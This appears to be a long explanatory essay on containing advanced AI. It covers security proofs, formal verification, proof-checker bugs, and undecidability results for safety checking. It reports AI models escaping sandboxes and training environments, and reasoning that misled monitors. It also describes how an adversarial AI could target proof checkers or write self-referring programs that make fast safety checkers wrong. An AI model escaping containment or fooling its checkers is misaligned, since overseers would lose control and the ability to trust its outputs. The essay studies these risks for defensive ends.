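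Companies can add each discovered route to the list, and OpenAI has used its own models to look for more. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that these models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. In a separate incident a month earlier, a research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

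Testers can also use the results of such a search to estimate roughly how much it missed. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the size of the sample. If testers recorded 200 escapes and ten routes appeared only once, about 5% of further escapes would use a route they had not seen. But this holds only if the further escapes come from the same sort of search. A more capable AI, or one that deliberately avoided known routes, could find new ones far more often.

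Some safeguards don't require the controller to know the route in advance. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining sandboxing, alignment training, monitoring and safeguards that block actions. OpenAI had not been running its monitors of agents' written reasoning on the July tests, but later found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Anthropic's new monitors of written reasoning, however, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning misled them into treating the real internet as a simulation.

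## What a security proof establishes

Monitoring can catch an attack that uses an unknown route, but a controller would rather have a guarantee that no route works. Cryptographers have produced such guarantees since the 1940s. A security proof shows that, under stated assumptions, no adversary of a stated kind can break a stated property of a system.

### The game inside the proof

Many security proofs describe a game between a challenger, who runs the system honestly, and an adversary, who tries to break it. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced definitions of this type for encryption in the early 1980s. A simple version goes as follows:

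1. The challenger picks a secret key at random.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length and sends both to the challenger.
3. The challenger tosses a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and returns the result, called the ciphertext.
4. The adversary guesses which message the challenger encrypted.

Letting the adversary choose the two messages covers cases where an eavesdropper has already narrowed down what a message could say. For example, an eavesdropper may know that an order is either "attack" or "retreat". If an adversary can't tell which of two messages of its own choosing was encrypted, the ciphertext won't help that eavesdropper work out which order was sent.

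The adversary model lists what the adversary can see, do and compute. Here the adversary sees one ciphertext but not the key or the coin, and the model may also limit its computing time. The winning condition is that the adversary guesses the coin correctly. Since blind guessing wins half the time, the theorem is that every adversary in the model wins with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is zero or very small.

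A security proof makes a claim about every strategy available to the adversary, so nobody has to foresee which one it will use. The strategy is treated as an unknown, just as a proof that two odd numbers always add up to an even one treats the numbers as unknowns instead of trying them all. The proof that checkers is a draw had to include a reply to each of the opponent's moves. A security proof can often avoid such a list by relying only on what information reaches the adversary or how much computing it can do.

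### The one-time pad

Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a method called the one-time pad is secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power. The message is a string of binary digits (bits), and the key is a random string of the same length. The sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1. For example, the key 0110 turns the message 1011 into the ciphertext 1101. The recipient, who has the same key, flips the same bits back.

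An eavesdropper who sees the ciphertext 1101 cannot narrow down the message. For each of the 16 possible four-bit messages, exactly one key turns it into 1101, and all 16 keys are equally likely. Every ciphertext therefore has probability 1/16, whichever message the sender chose.

The rest of the proof takes a few lines. Suppose an adversary follows any strategy for turning a ciphertext into a guess, and let A be its average chance of guessing "first message" across the 16 ciphertexts. If the challenger encrypted the first message, the adversary wins with probability A. If the challenger encrypted the second, it wins with probability 1 − A. The coin makes the two cases equally likely, so its overall chance of winning is

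½A + ½(1 − A) = ½

The adversary's strategy cancels out of the calculation, so the result is one half even if the strategy takes a billion years to compute or comes from a mind that no human understands. Trying every key doesn't help, because for a five-character message it would produce every possible five-character text exactly once.

The security proof for the one-time pad guarantees only that the message stays secret, and only if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. Soviet agencies issued duplicate pages of some of their pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read parts of the messages. The pad also does nothing to stop tampering. If 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no", an adversary that can alter the ciphertext can reverse the answer without learning what it was.

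### A proof by reduction

Keys as long as the message are impractical for most uses. A common alternative is to use a program called a pseudorandom generator to stretch a short random seed, perhaps 256 bits, into a long string that serves as the pad.

Shannon's argument no longer applies, because an adversary with unlimited computing power could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and see which one turns the ciphertext into one of its two messages. The adversary model must therefore limit computing time, and the proof must assume that no program within that limit can tell the generator's output from a truly random string with more than a tiny advantage over guessing.

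A proof by reduction shows that anyone who broke the encryption could also defeat the generator. Suppose some adversary wins the encryption game 60% of the time. An analyst can use that adversary to build a tester that receives a string and decides whether it is random or came from the generator. The tester acts as the challenger and uses the string as its pad. If the adversary guesses correctly, the tester answers "generator". Otherwise it answers "random".

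If the string is truly random, the adversary faces a one-time pad and wins exactly half the time, so the tester answers "generator" in 50% of cases. If the string came from the generator, the tester gives that answer in 60% of cases. This ten-point gap contradicts the assumption, so if the assumption is true, no such adversary exists within the computing limit, minus a small allowance for the tester's own work.

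The analyst doesn't need to know how the adversary works, because the tester only runs it and looks at its guess. If the advantage against the generator is at most one in a trillion, so is the advantage against one encrypted message. For a million messages, each using its own seed, the bound from the same kind of argument is one in a million.

Nobody has proved the assumption for any generator. In its usual form, the assumption covers every polynomial-time adversary, and proving it would also show that P ≠ NP. The evidence for the assumption is that skilled people have looked for a shortcut and failed to find one. The reduction therefore still requires some foresight, but about one short mathematical problem instead of a whole encryption system. That problem is easier for outsiders to study, but it may still have a solution that only a stronger searcher would find.

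### When the hard problem is easier than expected

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Their researchers made the discoveries independently, during tests of unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

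A reduction remains valid even if the mathematical problem it relies on turns out to be easier than cryptographers had assumed. Breaking the system is still at least as hard as solving that problem, but this guarantees less security than they had thought.

New mathematics can have weaknesses too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack didn't affect any system in use. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone could check the attack by running it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. No comparable check can show that a scheme has no weakness. According to the joint statement, cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving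 repeated attempts to break them", and that trust depends on how good the attempts were.

A controller that relies on such an assumption therefore needs to be able to replace it quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They could move the date up because, as far as anyone knows, they learned of the weaknesses before an attacker used them. An adversarial AI that found the same weaknesses would have no reason to disclose them.

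### When the real system goes beyond the model

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote a compression program called lean-zip and proved properties of it in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, which kirancodes published in April, describes using a Claude agent to attack the program. kirancodes first removed the proofs and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the program had been verified. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

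One bug could make the part that reads archive files run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part. The other bug could corrupt memory. It was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs to run, and the proofs assumed that the runtime worked correctly. The components that a proof assumes are correct make up its trusted computing base, and an error in them can affect every program that depends on them.

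The result supports verification but also shows its limits. An earlier study, which kirancodes cites, found the same pattern in the CompCert compiler, with bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages. In containment, however, an adversarial AI would concentrate on whatever the proof left out. A proof about sandbox software also wouldn't have helped in Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests, where someone had left the internet connection open.

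### When the checker is wrong

Large proofs need a computer to check them. In Lean, a component called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel is sound, meaning it accepts only valid proofs, people can accept a proof from a source they don't trust.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean's kernel accepted. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof was invalid. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel had failed to check part of one kind of definition. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows, and reported the flaw. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour.

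A second checker, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof. Different programmers had written it to catch this sort of error, and it didn't have the kernel's flaw. But Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated flaw, and the disproof relied on both flaws. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen a report of the nanoda flaw. Lean (2026) recommended that anyone who might receive malicious proofs update both programs.

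Six days earlier, Lean (2026) had fixed another kernel error, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described an error outside the kernel that made a nonsensical proof look as though Lean had checked it.

Opinions differ on how much a second checker helps. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case of a second checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel with a specialised AI, and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. This supports using two checkers, although the mistakes came from a deliberate search and not from false proofs that people had believed.

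Mathematicians are unlikely to come across such flaws by accident. An AI under pressure to produce an acceptable proof has a reason to look for them, just as it would have a reason to look for bugs in a Mario game. A controller that accepts proofs from an adversarial AI must therefore treat the proof checker as a possible target.

### When the theorem is the wrong one

A proof checker can work perfectly and still accept a theorem that isn't useful. Lean-zip's main theorem, taken alone, would also be true of a "compression" program that left every file unchanged. A theorem can even be vacuous, meaning it is true for a trivial reason. For example, every AI meets the requirement that it "never escapes while its computer is both on and off". *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines failures of this kind in verified code written by language models.

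Translating a claim from ordinary language into formal language can also change its meaning. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. Even if the two differ, a Lean proof still establishes its own formal statement. But a controller who wants to know whether an AI is contained has to judge whether the formal statement captures what "contained" means, which Lean's kernel can't check.

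Formal checking still catches many errors that human readers miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45% of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, and that the three papers since retracted over a sign error had none. Xena recommends further tests before relying on Lean code written by an AI.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs of this kind from software to an AI's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces auditable evidence that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

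One argument for security proofs is that testing alone can't give enough confidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Testing also can't easily rule out that an AI recognises when it is being tested. On this view, present methods resemble early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

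In a small invented example, an AI controls the heater of a chemical tank, and the specification is that the tank never exceeds 100 degrees. According to the world model, the heater adds at most 5 degrees a minute, the tank loses at least 3 degrees a minute when the heater is off, and outside influences add at most 2 degrees a minute. Once a minute, a simple device checks the temperature and keeps the heater off for the next minute if the tank is above 90 degrees.

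If the tank is at 90 degrees or below at one check, it can be at most 90 + 5 + 2 = 97 at the next. If it is above 90, the heater is off and the tank cools by at least 3 − 2 = 1 degree. A tank that starts at or below 97 therefore stays at or below 97 at every later check. This holds however often the AI asks for heat, and for whatever reason. To confirm it, the verifier only has to check the two calculations above.

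Dalrymple and colleagues accept an absolute guarantee, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing time increases. They want society to set the acceptable level of risk, ideally through collective deliberation. Their most demanding condition is that the world model should cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification. Where possible, the model should err on the side of caution by allowing for more than can really happen.

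### The argument that only proof is enough

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control over an AI more intelligent than people. However intelligent it becomes, it "can't do what's provably impossible". They think that if no proof of safety exists, a malicious AI will very likely find and exploit a vulnerability.

One proposal uses the fact that a proof can be hard to find but easy to check. One program that can check proofs in any area of mainstream mathematics is only 300 lines long. An untrusted AI could therefore write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and the controller would have to trust only the specification and the checker. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code.

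Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce the requirement for proof, so that powerful chips would run only programs with a valid proof, and DNA synthesis machines would make only designs proved safe. They expect the programs that run on such hardware to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to verify. AI would help extract what a network has learned and rewrite it in this form.

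They admit that nobody knows how to formalise a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct". They suggest starting with clearer requirements, for example that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Humans would keep control of writing the specifications, with help from AI. In 2023, they thought the two really hard steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does.

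### How cheap proofs have become

AI has since made both of those steps much easier. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs and prove that they met formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, 44% in Verus, a tool for the Rust language, and 27% in Lean. On an older Dafny benchmark, in which the model only has to supply missing parts of a proof, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 96% counts tasks solved by any of the models, while the best single model solved about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

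By 2026, AI was writing proofs on a scale that no human team could match. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines.

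Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a company called Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They show that programs exit normally, without crashes or memory errors, but only for 239 entry points into the libraries, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and within a mathematical model of the computer (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

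In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, reported proofs about the machine code of the messaging service Signal, including a proof that an attacker who steals current keys can't use them to read past messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines but rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and describe how the processor behaves. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole of Signal's library.

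Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications, building models and choosing assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Signal figures fit it. AI wrote the proofs, and people still have to judge mainly the 26,000 trusted lines.

### Whether the difficulty has only moved

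Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds object that guaranteed safe AI moves the difficulty into the world model. Proofs about software are easier because a processor follows known rules, but Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. To prove that a DNA design is harmless, an analyst would need a model of everything the molecule might do in a human body, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model.

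Even for conventional software, proving that a program never harms anything else is harder than proving that it resists attack, because the proof requires a model of everything the program might affect as well as the program itself. That includes undiscovered bugs in other people's databases that a series of ordinary requests could trigger.

Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete account of the basic laws behind everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering has formal models of its own field. Critics answered that knowing the basic laws doesn't give engineers a usable model. Engineers mostly connect the laws to real materials through experiments and approximations suited to each case, and they add safety margins for what they can't calculate.

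Cautious world models partly solve this problem. An analyst can prove that a tank stays cool without predicting the weather, by setting an upper bound on how much heat the weather can add. But a more cautious bound can make the proof impossible. If the analyst allows for outside influences of 6 degrees a minute instead of 2, the tank could keep warming with the heater off, and no setting of the device would be safe. If the analyst assumes 2 and the true figure is 6, the proof still succeeds, but the tank could reach 101 degrees within a minute.

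Omohundro also described securing the infrastructure around an AI, a narrower aim than proving that the AI will always behave well. Engineers would design software, cryptography and hardware that can be proved secure against a specified class of adversaries. This doesn't require modelling the AI's mind, and the 2026 proofs suggest that much of the software part is achievable. Social systems would also have to resist manipulation, which is much harder to specify.

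An AI could still act outside the secured infrastructure, for example by building its own in a hidden place. Omohundro accepts that this could be a huge problem. The full solution would require every AI to run on proven infrastructure, and he expects the risk to be highest before that happens.

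## Proofs that no general safety check exists

Each proof in the last section covers a particular system. A controller might prefer a program that could read the code of any AI and always report correctly whether it is safe. No such program can exist, for reasons Alan Turing worked out in 1936. Several papers conclude that nobody can contain or verify an advanced AI, but the mathematics supports only a narrower claim.

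### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to predict, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program can show that it stops, but not that it runs forever, because a program that is still running might stop later.

Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. If somebody had a perfect predictor, they could write a program called Contrary, which takes another program's code and uses the predictor to check whether that program halts when given its own code as input. Contrary then does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own code, either prediction is wrong, so a perfect predictor can't exist.

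Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing the letter X. No algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, which are often easy to answer, such as whether the program is longer than 100 lines.

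### The containment theorem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies these ideas to an AI far more intelligent than any human. It assumes a best case for the controller, in which people have already defined harm precisely enough for a computer. Given any program and input, a perfect harm detector would correctly determine whether running that program on that input would harm humans. The controller could use it to block every harmful run and allow all the others.

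The proof that no such detector exists has five steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I, without knowing whether T halts on I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect the outside world. If that run ever stops, HaltHarm performs an action that harms humans.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T halts on I.
4. Run the detector on HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T halts on I, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.
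5. The detector would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program a computer can run and that it can take at least one harmful action. Neither assumption requires intelligence, since an ordinary programming language connected to a dangerous machine would satisfy both.

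The conclusion depends heavily on the definition of containment. A machine counts as containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. A controller that never switches the machine on prevents all harm but doesn't meet this definition. The theorem therefore rules out a controller that perfectly sorts programs into harmful and harmless, but leaves open whether a controller can prevent all harm by also stopping some harmless programs.

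Fox (2024) raised a different objection in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Rice's theorem applies only to what a program computes, whereas containment may also depend on how the program computes it. For example, a program could produce the same output as a harmless one but briefly write a secret into its memory, where someone watching could read it. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether containment is decidable, though he suspects it is undecidable. However, the HaltHarm proof doesn't need Rice's theorem, and it would also work for Fox's wider definition as long as running T in isolation leaks nothing.

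### What a checker can still do

People can still settle particular cases of an undecidable question, as Fox also notes. One example is identifying busy beavers, which Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how difficult containment is. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before stopping. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. As of 2016, nobody had proved whether about 40 of the machines with five internal states ever stop. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled this for all five-state machines with a computer-checked proof.

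A controller doesn't need to settle every case, because it can reject any program that it cannot prove safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the exact condition for this to work. There must be a set that contains every program the controller has to be able to admit and no unsafe ones, and a computer must be able to check whether any given program is in it. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside an operating system's core, works this way.

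This strictness means rejecting some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle tested the simplest possible rule, which admits a machine only if no harmful action appears anywhere in its description. The rule admitted 71.9% of all safe machines with three states and 47.3% of safe machines with five. The safe machines it rejected contained a harmful action that they would never reach. More careful checks reject fewer safe programs. In a test of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language, such checks settled whether 98.2% of the programs were safe and were never wrong.

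Any checker that never approves an unsafe program must also reject some harmless ones. For any such checker, someone can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and does harm if it finds one. No such certificate can exist, because the program would find it and do harm, and the checker would have approved an unsafe program. The program is therefore harmless, but the checker never approves it. Pérez-Acle proves that this program need be only slightly longer than the checker.

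A controller would lose nothing by refusing to run that program. The same is true of another of Pérez-Acle's examples, which checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does harm if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true. The theorems don't establish how many useful programs a controller would have to reject, which is the important question for it.

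Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence working on epidemics or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language and information about the whole world, which would put it beyond the reach of formal verification. This is a judgement about what a useful system would need, separate from their theorem. People can still prove things about programs written in general-purpose languages, as the 2026 proofs about open-source libraries show. The lack of an adequate model of the world is a more serious obstacle to verification, but it is unrelated to the halting problem.

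How much a checker can confirm also depends on the rule. Pérez-Acle compares three rules for programs with no time limit.

| Rule | Can a checker eventually confirm every violation? | Can it eventually confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

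If a program will perform a forbidden action, the controller can confirm this by running it in a simulation for long enough. Leaks are harder to confirm. If a program publishes a report for one value of a secret and nothing for another, the missing report may only be late. Similarly, a program that has not answered a request may still answer it later. Pérez-Acle suggests requiring visible actions where possible, such as publishing a signed record before doing anything else. A program that does this has met the requirement, whatever it does later.

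### Would it help to build only machines that halt?

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI. They propose building AIs from proven parts so that every system always halts. Many neural networks already halt when producing a single output, because they perform a fixed number of operations such as additions and multiplications.

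If the network's input also has a fixed length, a checker could in principle try every input and test each output. Melo and colleagues call this problem "decidable, though intractable". The number of possible black-and-white images of 100 by 100 dots has 3,011 digits. It takes less computation to test each output as the network produces it and replace any unacceptable output with a harmless default. Every output then passes the test, but people still have to write a test that recognises harm.

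An AI agent weakens the guarantee because it runs a network repeatedly in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They acknowledge that a system that halts may still be misaligned, but argue that halting makes its alignment possible to check.

Knowing that a program always halts isn't enough to make its safety decidable if its inputs can be any length. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program T on a fixed input I for n steps, and does harm if T has stopped by then. It halts for every n, but it is harmless for every n only if T never halts on I, so a checker that could always tell whether such programs are harmless would solve the halting problem. A fixed limit on the total number of steps is a stronger requirement than halting, and it removes this difficulty because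 a program that must stop within a million steps can read only a limited amount of input.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this solves only the local problem of verifying one fixed finite system. A checker can do that by exhaustive search, though the search may take far too long. But no algorithm can tell, for every safety property, whether it holds across all finite hardware configurations. This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Any computation that halts fits into some finite machine, but there is no general way to tell in advance how large that machine must be, so a search through ever larger machines may never end.

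Gumbau Mezquita's second argument concerns AIs that modify themselves. He represents a modification as a rule that turns one program into another, and uses Rice's theorem to show that for a broad class of such rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the change will leave it as safe or unsafe as before. He concludes that a lasting safety certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

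A controller that decides what hardware its AI runs on needs a guarantee only for the machines it owns, and perhaps for those it plans to buy, rather than for all finite configurations. If it wants a guarantee for every size, it may still be able to prove one for its own design, because a short argument can cover infinitely many cases, as in the chemical tank example. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that works for all designs and properties, but not such proofs.

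The conclusion about self-modification is also stronger than the theorem supports. For example, an AI could add one answer to a lookup table every day, always from an endless list whose entries people have proved harmless. It would never stop changing what it computes, yet a single proof would cover all its future versions. More usefully, a controller could require a proof of safety for each new version before it runs, and keep the proof checker where the AI cannot modify it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that it can help to restrict the permitted changes or pause the system to check each new version, but counts the lost flexibility and the delay as sacrifices.

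He also doubts that one AI can supervise another. A supervisor as general as the AI would itself need verifying, while a weaker one could miss misbehaviour outside the sample it observes. The objection to weaker supervisors assumes that they judge only by samples of behaviour, but a small proof checker can check a proof instead.

The wider guarantee matters if the controller no longer decides what runs. An AI that had copied itself onto unknown computers, or could write and start its own successors without checks, might end up in almost any configuration. A proof about the original system would then no longer apply, so a controller has good reason to keep control of what runs.

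### Safe, trusted and generally capable

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that an AI cannot have three properties at once. They define the properties as follows:

- An AI is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- An AI is trusted if people assume that it is safe, and may therefore use its safety as a premise in their own proofs.
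- An AI is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version, the AI always gives an answer and doesn't use randomness. The proof uses a program that gives the AI the program's own code and the question "Does this program always stop?" The program loops forever if the AI answers yes and stops at once otherwise.

A safe AI cannot answer yes, because doing so would make the answer false. The program therefore stops. A human who trusts the AI can use this argument to prove that the program stops, but the AI can never say so, which means it is not an AGI by the definition above.

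The conclusion depends on the word "every" in the definition of AGI. An AI that solved all problems except a few strange ones about itself would still fail to meet that definition. The conclusion also depends on trust, because the human could not complete the proof without the premise that the AI is safe. A program that consults a person and does the opposite of what they say would defeat a human in the same way, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that humans are superior.

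Similar results hold under weaker requirements. One concerns whether a program stops within a fixed time. A human who trusts the AI can answer with a proof of constant length, but a safe AI must say "don't know" unless it takes almost the whole time to answer. In another, the AI only has to give probabilities that are correct to within 0.25, but it still gives no answer for some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

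"Safe" here means only that the AI never makes a false claim. An AI could do great damage and still count as safe, as would one that answered "don't know" to everything. The theorem therefore has little direct bearing on containment. It does matter to a controller that wants to use an AI as a checker, because a checker that never errs must sometimes decline to answer.

### Safety statements too complex to prove

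In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims that any fixed verifier will fail to verify some true statements about safety because those statements contain too much information. The information in a string of digits is measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity.

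Hasan encodes each action by an AI as a string containing the input, the output and the policy the output should follow. The verifier is a fixed proof system that never proves anything false. Hasan's theorem is that, once n is large enough, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form "this string complies with the policy and has complexity above n".

Suppose it could. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of these statements, and print the string. The program would need to contain only the search procedure and the number n, which takes few digits to write, so for n equal to a billion the whole program might be a few thousand digits long. But then a short program would have printed a string that supposedly no short program can print.

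This argument is valid, but it uses only the claim about complexity. Gregory Chaitin already showed in the 1970s that a fixed proof system cannot prove that a string's complexity exceeds some limit. Hasan then concludes that no verifier can certify all the compliant strings above a given complexity, which doesn't follow. Suppose the policy only requires the string to end in 0. Half of all strings comply, including some very complex ones, and a verifier can confirm each one by checking its last digit.

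Hasan's conclusion therefore depends on what "certify" means. It holds if certifying a string means proving both that it complies and that it is complex, but a controller needs only the proof of compliance. Hasan's recommendation that each output come with its own proof works in the example. Pérez-Acle's program, which is harmless but which no checker can approve, is a better example of a true safety statement that a fixed verifier fails to verify.

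### What an adversary changes

These theorems hold even without an opponent. HaltHarm has no goals and does not deceive anyone, and it would pose the same problem for a checker if someone had written it by accident. The difficulty comes entirely from the range of programs the checker must cover, whereas in the games between two teams much of it came from considering every reply by the other side. Planning with hidden information becomes undecidable in much the same way when a process has no last step.

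The difficult cases may be rare when there is no adversary. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs in a small language, and 1.6% of them were unsafe. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. A test that ran each program for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. These programs are not a sample of what real AI systems write, but they show that a simple test can work nearly all the time even when an impossibility theorem holds.

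An adversary can choose programs that a safety checker will misjudge. Suppose a controller lets programs run for an hour, and has a checker that predicts within a minute whether a program will do harm in that hour. An adversarial AI could submit a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program then makes the checker wrong by doing harm in the remaining 59 minutes if the answer is "safe", and doing nothing if the answer is "unsafe".

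Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was always right, while the seven faster ones were wrong at every time limit. In general, a checker that always answers correctly must sometimes take about as long as the program, so it can't be reliably faster than running the program in a sandbox.

Melo and colleagues describe a similar AI that contains a copy of its verifier and behaves normally on most inputs. In its impossibility proofs, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) also constructs adversarial candidates using programs that refer to their own code. Keeping the checker's code secret would make such programs harder to write, but they exist whether or not the AI can find them.

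Randomness doesn't help here, though it protected the inspector from a predictable loss. If a checker that tossed coins were right at least two thirds of the time on every program, a computer could work through the possible tosses and take the majority answer. That would give a checker that is always right and uses no randomness, which the theorems rule out.

A checker that approves only programs it can prove safe remains safe when an adversary chooses the programs, as long as its proofs and assumptions are sound. It doesn't approve the self-referring program. The adversary can still make the checker less useful, for example by writing helpful programs in a form that is hard to verify, which tempts the controller to relax its standards.

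A checker that guesses, such as a model trained to recognise dangerous code, is much more vulnerable because an adversarial AI can search for its mistakes, as attackers did with the Go program KataGo.

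## Making the game simple enough to analyse

A controller sets many of the rules of containment, including how long a run lasts, what the AI remembers, how many copies run and what they can send out. These choices can remove some of the difficulties described so far. For example, the Big Match is easy to solve when the last day is known, and an AI that starts each task without a record of earlier ones has fewer strategies. A proof that a class of games is hard therefore matters less if the controller can pick an easy game from that class.

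The controller can also use a bound, meaning a level of loss that no strategy of the AI can exceed, instead of a full solution. Suppose the AI may only choose one of 1,024 answers, and the worst result of acting on any of them is a wasted afternoon. The controller then loses at most an afternoon, whatever the AI wants and however clever it is, so nobody has to predict which answer it will choose.

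### Giving the AI extra powers in the model

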